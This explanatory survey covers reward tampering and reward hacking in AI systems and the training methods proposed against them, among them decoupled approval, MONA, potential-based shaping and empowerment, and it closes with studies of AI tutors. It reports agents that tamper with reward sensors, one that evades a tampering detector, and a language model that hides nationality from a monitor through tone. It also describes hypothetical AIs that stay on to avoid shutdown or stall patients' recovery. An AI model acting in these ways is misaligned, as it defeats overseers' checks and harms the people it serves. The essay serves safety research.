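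*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that is uncertain what its makers want. The agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It gives losing a two-thirds chance of being worth −1 and a one-third chance of being worth +1. It can also make its sensor report any reward.

Without further restrictions, the agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and set the sensor to report 1. If it trusts that report, it becomes certain that losing is good, because only then could a loss earn a reward of 1. It therefore values the result at 1. The agent has manipulated its evidence to support the goal that is less likely to be correct but easier to satisfy.

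Everitt and Hutter's remedy uses two predictions about every state that an action might lead to. One is the probability that the sensor will report a given reward, and the other is the probability that the true utility function assigns that reward to the state. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree. Here the forged report is certain to be 1, but the agent thinks there is only a one-third chance that a loss deserves 1, so the rule forbids the forgery. An honest loss is worth

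2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

on average, which is worse than the neutral position, so the agent tries not to lose.

The rule still allows the agent to learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where you can learn that there is milk by seeing it, but deciding to look should not make you any more confident that it is there. They prove that, under the rule, the agent chooses actions by the states it expects them to produce rather than the rewards it expects to see. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading, which is a considerable advantage over penalties.

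They also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. A standard agent always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states that did not distort the reward.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it doesn't establish that the method works over a long sequence of actions. It also requires the two sets of predictions to match whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter had no robust way to ensure this. The agent could still break its sensor by accident, or someone else could tamper with it.

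### Asking about an action the agent may not take

These designs specify what an agent maximises, but a developer who trains a neural network chooses a learning algorithm and gets whatever behaviour it produces. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore examines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens. This makes its approach less vulnerable to Turner's objection that training on reward does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward.

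Their method relies on approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent can then aim for the highest approval at each step without planning for future rewards. It could still earn false approval by tampering, so the method adds a second safeguard. At each step the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and trains only on the supervisor's answer.

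Suppose the agent can collect an apple, which deserves an approval of 1, or move a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives. At first it chooses each action half the time. The average scores are:

| | Asks about the action it takes | Asks about a separately chosen action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting the apple | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Moving the block | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

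If the agent asks the supervisor about the same action it takes, training strengthens moving the block. If it chooses the action to ask about separately from the action to take, it moves the block half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores. Collecting the apple still scores 1 higher than moving the block, so training strengthens collecting the apple, even though the supervisor never detects the tampering.

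The team tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Agents explore rooms and collect apples. Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't affect, but REALab stores it as the distance between two blocks on the floor. An agent that bumps into a block or carries it off changes its own feedback. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading after that.

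In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| From ordinary reward, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
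| From approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| From approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| From the true reward, which it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with ordinary reward went for the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent that learned from approval of its own actions collected apples until its route took it past a block, then tampered with the block. Choosing the two actions separately reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably disturbed the blocks by accident. In a version that used a different learning algorithm, Q-learning, tampering also fell, from 26% to 12%.

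The detector's results show a risk of relying on penalties. It caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes that agent tampered without triggering the detector's shutdown.

The results somewhat overstate how well approval works, because the supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward. Human supervisors would make more mistakes, and may find it hard to judge an action they never see carried out. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could assess one by one.

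The more basic limit is that the defence assumes tampering raises the score of every action equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions can raise approval specifically for themselves. If the crossword assistant persuaded the woman that flattery was a kindness, she would approve more of flattery but not of hints. Training would then favour flattery even if the assistant asked her about flattery while doing something else.

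### Giving a reward-seeker what it wants

In 2026 Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposed a defence for systems that may already want reward. Some unintended preferences take almost no resources to satisfy. If a model wants a high score, developers could give it one as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The model would then have less reason to seize the score. The post compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but people who get hungry can still be good if there is enough food.

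Developers would first have to find out how large a benefit to offer the model. They could let it choose between a guaranteed benefit and, say, a 99% chance of whichever easily provided outcome it most prefers, and adjust the benefit until the model had no preference. They would then provide that benefit on every task where the model appeared to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. The benefit could be a maximum reward used to calculate a training update that the developers never apply to the deployed model.

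If the model's unintended preferences are all of this kind, it should try to take control only if its chance of success is greater than

0.99 × the probability it gives to the developers keeping their promise

A model that is 90% sure of the developers would need a chance of about 89%. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has a limited reward and risks being switched off, but here the developers deliberately bring the model close to its limit. The misaligned reward-seeker that Qi and colleagues trained might suit this treatment, since they found no sign that it wanted reward beyond the current episode.

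The proposal has had only a very small trial. Its author showed Claude Opus 4.6 a draft and offered it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for doing a task well, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. Claude reluctantly chose the donation in one attempt and rejected both options in the other. It generally denied having preferences of its own. That may have been true, or Claude may have thought it should disown such preferences, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the method can identify them.

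Redwood Research discusses several objections to the method. A model that already has nearly all the reward it wants may put in less effort, and retraining it to work harder might make it harder to satisfy. The model may not believe the developers' promise, especially since they can influence so much of what it believes. It may also have more ambitious goals. If its motivation is 90% reward and 10% a desire for power, satisfying the first could leave power as its main aim, although it could still lose the promised reward if the developers caught it. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to restrain systems vastly more powerful than people, and thinks it is best used to get honest work out of earlier ones.

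### A secure record and a finished grid

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that preventing tampering still leaves "the problem of specifying a good reward function". In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, that problem hardly arises, because the user knows she wants diamonds and two settings are enough to express it. It is harder to specify a good reward function for the crossword, which the woman wants to solve herself. A direct learner might discover this, but only if some of the reward functions it considers depend on who found the answers. If they all depend only on the final grid, no amount of evidence will lead it to the right one.

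If the designers protect the record completely but still reward finished puzzles, the assistant can no longer forge a result, and it scores highest by filling in the grid every evening before the user can start.

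## Rewarding the AI's steps instead of its results

Designers who want the crossword assistant to give hints could reward its actions instead of the finished grid. They might score the whole sequence of actions or each action separately. Either way, the assistant can get more reward for giving hints than for solving the puzzle instantly. But rewarding a step can also give an AI system a reason never to move past it.

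### A reward for following the right path

Everitt and Hutter show that if a deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward avoids input tampering. A deterministic policy always picks the same action after the same history, so the designers can check from the history whether the agent has followed the policy so far, and reward it only while it has. An agent that stops to cover its camera has deviated from the policy and gets no further reward, whatever the camera shows.

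In the grid with the fake diamonds, the agent would receive such a reward only if it took one step up, one step to the right and then stopped, which is all it needs to do to gather the diamond. But the designers must already know this policy to write the reward, and Everitt and Hutter point out that it would typically be easier to program the agent to follow the policy directly. A useful reward would be given for finishing the task by any legitimate route, but it would then have to detect every trick, as Dewey's utility function would.

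A suitable policy may not even exist. In an unfamiliar or partly random environment, the agent has to react to what happens, so its observations must contain some information about how the task is going.

For the crossword, the designers could reward the assistant only for following the policy "give a hint when she asks, and otherwise do nothing". Giving hints would then earn more than filling in the grid, which no reward based on the final grid can achieve. But the assistant wouldn't learn which hints are good unless someone also judged hints that the designers didn't foresee.

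### Marking the working

In process supervision, a grader scores each step of an AI system's work. If a language model makes two errors that cancel out in a maths problem, it loses marks that a grader checking only the answer would have given it. Developers often train another model, called a process reward model, to do this grading. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of these models much less than those of models that score only the outcome.

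Hacking also depends on how training combines the marks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a finding that adding up the marks is a main cause of hacking, and that using the lowest mark among the remaining steps reduces it. Suppose a sound solution has three steps, each marked 0.9, for a total of 2.7. A bad solution has one error marked 0.1 and ten true but useless statements marked 0.9 each, for a total of 9.1, so a model trained on totals learns to pad. If the lowest mark is used instead, the sound solution gets 0.9 and the bad one gets 0.1, however many true statements are added.

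Step marks are expensive because accurate ones require expertise and careful annotation. When steps affect each other, the AI can also have a reason to take a step just because it makes a later check easier to pass, even if the grader finds nothing special about that step. This happens because ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards.

### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that closes this gap. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method changes what each action gets credit for:

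ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected rewards at all later steps

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

As in the REALab experiments, the overseer considers an action's later consequences when deciding whether to approve it, but has to predict them instead of observing them. An agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer can see are useful. It gains nothing by setting up a later trick, because the reward from the trick never counts towards the step that set it up. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they see no merit in the preparation.

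Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where such hacks were possible, using the same rewards for both.

In one setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

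The loan experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The researchers invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first had to rewrite each application without the nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text.

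With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model described her finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it emphasised how little money she had left. The monitor rarely flagged this. Changing the nationalities greatly reduced the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on them. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made almost no difference to its score.

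The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data for a neural network agent. With ordinary training, the agent used this hack 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never used the hack and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

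These are toy settings with hacks the researchers arranged in advance. Still, the coding and loan experiments are good evidence for the mechanism. The overseer's feedback was the same under both kinds of training, so better supervision can't explain the difference.

### What the overseer can't foresee

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model decide on each rewritten application and based approval on how well that decision turned out. The model being trained soon learned to write in a tone that swayed the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

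Consulting better forecasters can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how much reward a rewritten application would lead to, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. It is safer for overseers to approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves, but then the agent can't learn any plan that they couldn't carry out. People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best approach will often be in between, with the overseer judging how useful an action looks if the agent carries on from there.

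Some good plans will still look bad to the overseer. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder. The move, the 37th of their second game, turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. In Go, rewarding surprising moves is safe because the rules determine who has won. When the reward is flawed, a plan that nobody understands may be either brilliant or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues accept worse performance to exclude both, but they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and patch.

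MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. The coding model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and a chatbot can flatter someone in one reply. The agent even has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. For longer hacks, MONA only removes the encouragement that this stage of training would have given, so a model may still pursue them if it picked up the tendency elsewhere.

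The AI can also fill in the crossword in a single step. MONA would discourage this only if the overseer rated it well below giving a hint, and for that the overseer has to know that the woman wants to solve the puzzle herself. But the overseer's approval can at least reflect this preference, since it doesn't have to depend on the final grid.

Real overseers also make mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox and found that agents could still do the task without hacking, though they had to plan more than one step ahead when the errors were large. In March 2026 Heath replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples. One small model estimated how likely each move was to belong to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained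 this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence both that learned approval is safe and that it makes agents incompetent, because longer training might have changed either figure.

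### The bicycle that went round in circles

The main objection to rewarding steps is that the steps can become goals in themselves. But designers have a good reason to add rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. An untrained AI that moves at random will hardly ever ride a bicycle to a distant goal, so a reward given only on arrival teaches it almost nothing.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and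 lost nothing on the way back. The CoastRunners boat similarly earned reward by repeatedly hitting targets that kept reappearing.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, also mention the bicycle, though in their version it circles the goal. They show that even a small reward for an intermediate step can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states:

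- **The common state**, where the true reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step.
- **The halfway state**, where the true reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- **The goal**, where the true reward is M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the halfway state and one at the goal. An average round therefore takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. An agent that stays in the halfway state earns −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can earn.

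Suppose the designers try to encourage progress by giving the agent a reward of 1 in the halfway state, where the true reward is −1. The agent then earns 21 for a full round, or about 0.21 per step, but it earns 1 per step by staying halfway.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps moving on to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays in the halfway state | −1 | 1 |

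An agent that maximises the proxy stops one step short of the goal and stays there. With these numbers, even a reward of 0.2 in the halfway state, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have been enough to cause this.

The example is so sensitive because the agent can rarely revisit the goal but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is promising but worth little in itself. The crossword has both features if the designers reward the assistant for each hint. The woman can finish the puzzle only once an evening, but she can ask for any number of hints, so the assistant would earn the most reward by giving vague ones that left her needing more.

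### When a learned reward mistakes means for ends

Designers can make this mistake without writing step rewards, because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen next. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will keep cooking them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

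The usual way of learning a reward from comparisons assumes that people judge only what happens in the clips they compare. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider the value of the state in which each clip ends, meaning the reward expected from then on. They prove that if people compare single moves from the same starting point, then with enough data the reward learned for each state equals that state's value plus a constant.

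In the three-state example, the halfway state has a value of about 18.6 and the goal about 19.8, if we set the value of the common state to zero. The two are close because the goal is only one step away. An agent that received these values as its reward would earn about 18.6 per step by waiting in the halfway state. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, but here even a proxy with only 7% value and 93% true reward makes staying halfway the best policy.

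Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often treat the disorder by exposing a patient to a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as washing their hands, and asking them to resist the compulsion. The patient might hold out for a minute at first and for longer as treatment progresses. Suppose developers learn a reward from people's choices between transcripts of professional sessions. The AI would probably be rewarded when a patient holds out for a minute, since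 that is a step towards recovery. But a patient who recovers stops coming, so the AI gets no more reward from them. It might therefore get its patients to resist for a minute again and again without ever curing them.

A well-meaning company would notice this and correct it, but the AI therapist might then settle on a different intermediate step. Similarly, if people want an AI system to shut down, a learned reward might give it credit for steps towards shutting down, and it would then have a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

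Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a possible remedy. The learning method could assume that people's choices reflect the rewards they anticipate, and estimate reward and value separately. Designers could then train the agent on the reward alone. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly, and their example shows that even a little value left in the reward estimate can cause trouble. But their theorem on slight mixing covers only that three-state example, so we don't yet know whether real tasks are as sensitive. The therapist example provides no evidence on this because nobody has built such a therapist.

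### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

There is a classic repair for badly designed step rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state a number called its potential, written Φ, which can stand for how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the weight given to later steps. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

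Suppose γ = 1 and the common state, the halfway state and the goal have potentials of 0, 1 and 2. Moving to the halfway state adds 1 to the reward, moving on to the goal adds another 1, and returning to the common state subtracts 2. A full loop therefore adds 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Staying in the halfway state adds 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets only the true reward of −1. The averages are again 0.19 for moving on and −1 for staying, so the agent moves on.

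Klassen applies the same idea to a simplified bicycle that receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. If each step towards the goal also adds 3, a step forward and a step back total 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can gain reward forever by going back and forth. If each step away from the goal also subtracts 3, the same two steps total 2 − 4 = −2, as they would with no extra reward.

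The cancellation also works when γ is less than 1. Over a long run, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight, so the two cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change where it started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless the designers know more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

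The designers can choose any potential without losing this guarantee, although a good choice makes learning faster. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state, because the agent can then find the best action by looking only at the next reward. If the agent received these values simply for being in a state, it would get stuck halfway. Using them as potentials avoids this, because the agent is rewarded for increasing the value, and staying put doesn't increase it. MONA's approval has a similar advantage if the overseer rates how much an action improves the situation rather than how promising the situation already is.

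For the crossword, however, this guarantee is a drawback. If filling in the grid earns the most reward before shaping, it still does afterwards. Suppose the designers set the potential to the number of answers the woman has found herself. With hints, she finds 17 answers, and the assistant collects 17 in extra reward. When the puzzle closes, the potential goes back to zero and the assistant loses all 17.

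If the designers let the assistant keep the 17, hints might earn more than filling in the grid. But this reward would no longer be potential-based shaping, because it would change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn to reach a goal, but it can't represent the steps as valuable in themselves.

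## Leaving the activity to the user

An overseer who grades the crossword assistant's steps will favour hints only if they know the woman wants to solve the puzzle herself. The assistant could try to learn this by asking her or watching what she does. To avoid the question, some researchers propose that an AI should protect a person's ability to act, whatever she wants to do with it.

### Asking and guessing

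Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that questions interrupt people and can make an assistant tiresome. They are writing about programmers, but any user would soon get annoyed with an assistant that asked before every task whether she would rather do it herself. *Who's in Charge?* suggests occasional check-ins instead, and training that accounts for how users fare in the long run.

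An assistant can also infer what a user wants by observing their behaviour. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which the person and the AI share one reward but only the person knows what it is. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe two difficulties. The person's real goal may not be among those the AI considers, and even a correct guess doesn't settle who should do what. Suppose someone wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could achieve this by carrying them, or by clearing a path and leaving them to walk.

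When the assistant is unsure, it should consider what each mistake would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filling in the grid costs the woman 1 if she wanted to solve it. Offering a hint costs her 0.05 if she only wanted a finished grid, because she has to ask again. If p is the chance that she wants to solve it, filling in the grid is the better guess only when

p × 1 < (1 − p) × 0.05

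which means that p must be below about 5%. The costs are so uneven because she can still get the whole grid after a hint, but she can't unsee the answers. With a tax return, the costs are the other way round.

### Keeping the user's options open

Du and colleagues avoid guessing the goal by rewarding the AI for the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens. If each action has a certain result, then

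empowerment = the logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach in a set number of steps

Using logarithms to base 2, a person who can reach only one situation has an empowerment of 0, and a person who can reach eight has an empowerment of 3. If results are uncertain, empowerment is the largest amount of information that her choice of actions could carry about the situation she ends up in. The AI then receives

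its reward for general aims, such as avoiding collisions + a weight × the person's empowerment

Suppose a person faces four closed doors. One is too small for her, and two of the others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening two well-chosen ones, because she can reach only two places either way.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The AI could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. These are the results when the person started in the centre with a block on every side:

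| How the AI decided what to move | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Inferred the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The AI that inferred goals sometimes pushed a block onto the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the AI got no new evidence and neither made progress. Empowerment avoided this but took nearly twice as many steps as inferring the goal correctly. It is therefore most useful when the designers can't list the likely goals.

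In a second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot shared the controls but could not see the site. Empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so the researchers instead measured how widely the craft's final position varied across ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Players also rated it higher for leaving them in control, but that difference could have been due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

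When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can reach many more places than one on the ground.

The crossword has the same problem. An assistant rewarded for the woman's empowerment would not fill in the grid, because a locked, completed grid leaves her nothing to change. But for the same reason, it would have an incentive to stop her from finishing. Hints would not increase its reward, since she can already write any letter in any square. The formula counts the situations she can reach, and a correct grid counts no more than a wrong one.

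*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) contains a somewhat reassuring theorem: over a long enough horizon, maximising a version of empowerment guarantees a person a minimum average reward. The theorem assumes that, with unlimited time, she could reach every possible situation, and that her behaviour aims to cover them all evenly. That might roughly describe someone who uses a robot for many different errands, but not a woman who wants to find one particular grid herself.

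### Writing only what is obvious

Ellis and colleagues applied empowerment to language models that suggest code while a person types. Routine code is predictable, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over what the program becomes. The assistant should write that code and stop where she has a real choice to make.

To train the assistant, the researchers took programs, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model estimate how likely the text after the cut was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of about 0.90, and all four about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

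Eighteen people compared this assistant with an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would enjoy using this one more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But it also made about a third fewer suggestions, each about half as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less. The threshold in this study was about 6%, low enough for a suggestion to include a choice or two that mattered.

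This method would fail on the crossword because it treats whatever a model can predict as not worth the person's time. A model that is good at crosswords can predict every letter, so it would fill in the whole grid. It would also write a student's next line of algebra, which is just as predictable, even though she learns by writing it herself.

### Agency as an aim of its own

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI can do exactly what people intend and still leave them with less control over their lives. Like Russell, they worry that an AI built to satisfy people will make them easier to satisfy, without needing to seek power or deceive anyone. In their simulations, an AI could change a person's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

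They define agency as having valuable goals to choose from in the future and the means to achieve them. They want an AI to choose the action with the highest total of

reward + the person's agency after the action

where agency adds up the value of each of her goals, taking into account how well she can achieve it. A large gain in one goal could then outweigh the complete loss of another. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the value of any goal that has got worse by an adjustable factor.

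As written, this doesn't work for the case they have in mind. Suppose crosswords, reading and friends each count for 3 in the woman's life, a total of 9. An action that raises reading to 10 and ends her crosswords gives 0 + 10 + 3 = 13. The factor makes no difference, because any number times zero is zero. Subtracting a penalty for each loss would fix this. With a penalty of twice the loss, the total would be 13 − 6 = 7, below the original 9, so the AI would leave her crosswords alone.

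The values are harder to obtain. Mitelut and colleagues stress that feeling in control differs from being in control, so designers can't just ask people how much control they have. They conclude that AI systems must increasingly make these judgements, because people can't foresee the effects of a very capable system's actions. But the formula counts only goals that promote well-being, so whoever makes the judgements also decides which of the woman's goals are good for her.

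Other work has found side effects of making human power an explicit aim. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and derives an objective that shares it fairly among people and over time. An AI pursuing this objective would have many desirable incentives, but it might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it, presumably because people can do less while it is paused. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can empower its user while leaving a bystander with fewer options.

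### What developers ask of their models

Developers now give their models guidance about this in ordinary language. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, Claude should just provide it. This changes if the person has said that they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

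This guidance handles the code and the homework well. The crossword case is less clear, because the woman may not care about improving, and one completed grid does her no lasting harm. Only the general test covers her, and to apply it Claude would have to work out that she does crosswords for the sake of solving them. The document describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so it isn't evidence of how often Claude behaves that way.

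The rule can be simpler for students. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a study mode that responds to a problem with hints and questions instead of an immediate answer. Researchers had already tested a similar tutor in a school.

### A thousand students and two chatbots

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. It ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

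The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice problems:

- **No AI:** students had their notes and textbook.
- **Plain chatbot:** students could also use GPT-4 through a page much like ChatGPT.
- **Guarded tutor:** students used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. It also had the teachers' correct solution to each problem and their notes on common mistakes.

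The scores below for the two AI groups combine the average without AI and the estimated effect of each tool:

| | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

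Most of the students seem to have asked the chatbot for the answer and copied it. The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked for one, but Bastani and colleagues found that its reasoning errors lowered scores on the practice problems and not on the matching exam questions. If it had harmed learning by teaching wrong methods, students should have repeated those errors in the exam. They also failed to correct arithmetic mistakes that they knew enough to catch.

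Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. A developer who relied on their opinions would have missed the chatbot's harm and believed the tutor had a benefit that didn't exist.

The experiment is strong evidence that unrestricted answers can damage learning, but weaker evidence about why the guarded tutor did not. That tutor withheld answers and also had better information, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Students more than doubled their practice scores with it but did no better in the exam than students who used the textbook, so a tutor rewarded for practice scores would look very successful without teaching more than the textbook did.

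### Does withholding the answer help?

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review published by the AI Hub for Education in November 2026, collected the best studies so far. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Their strictness is sensible, because an audit described in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) found serious flaws in studies that pool research on AI in education. Reporting on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) noted that almost every promising use came with caveats.

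Students generally learned more when they used AI to explain material or guide their practice than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. In one study of 211 American undergraduates, those who used AI mainly for drafting wrote better essays, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. The students chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways too.

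Withholding answers did not always help. In an experiment the review describes, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Some saw the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The first group did better on a later test, although the second group reported working harder and feeling more independent. Another study found no significant benefit from making students attempt a task before they could use AI.

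Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may explain why the results differed from those at the Turkish school, where teachers had written the notes that the hints were based on. In Cao's experiment the AI produced the guidance itself. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the two groups of students also differed in age, subject and the model they used.

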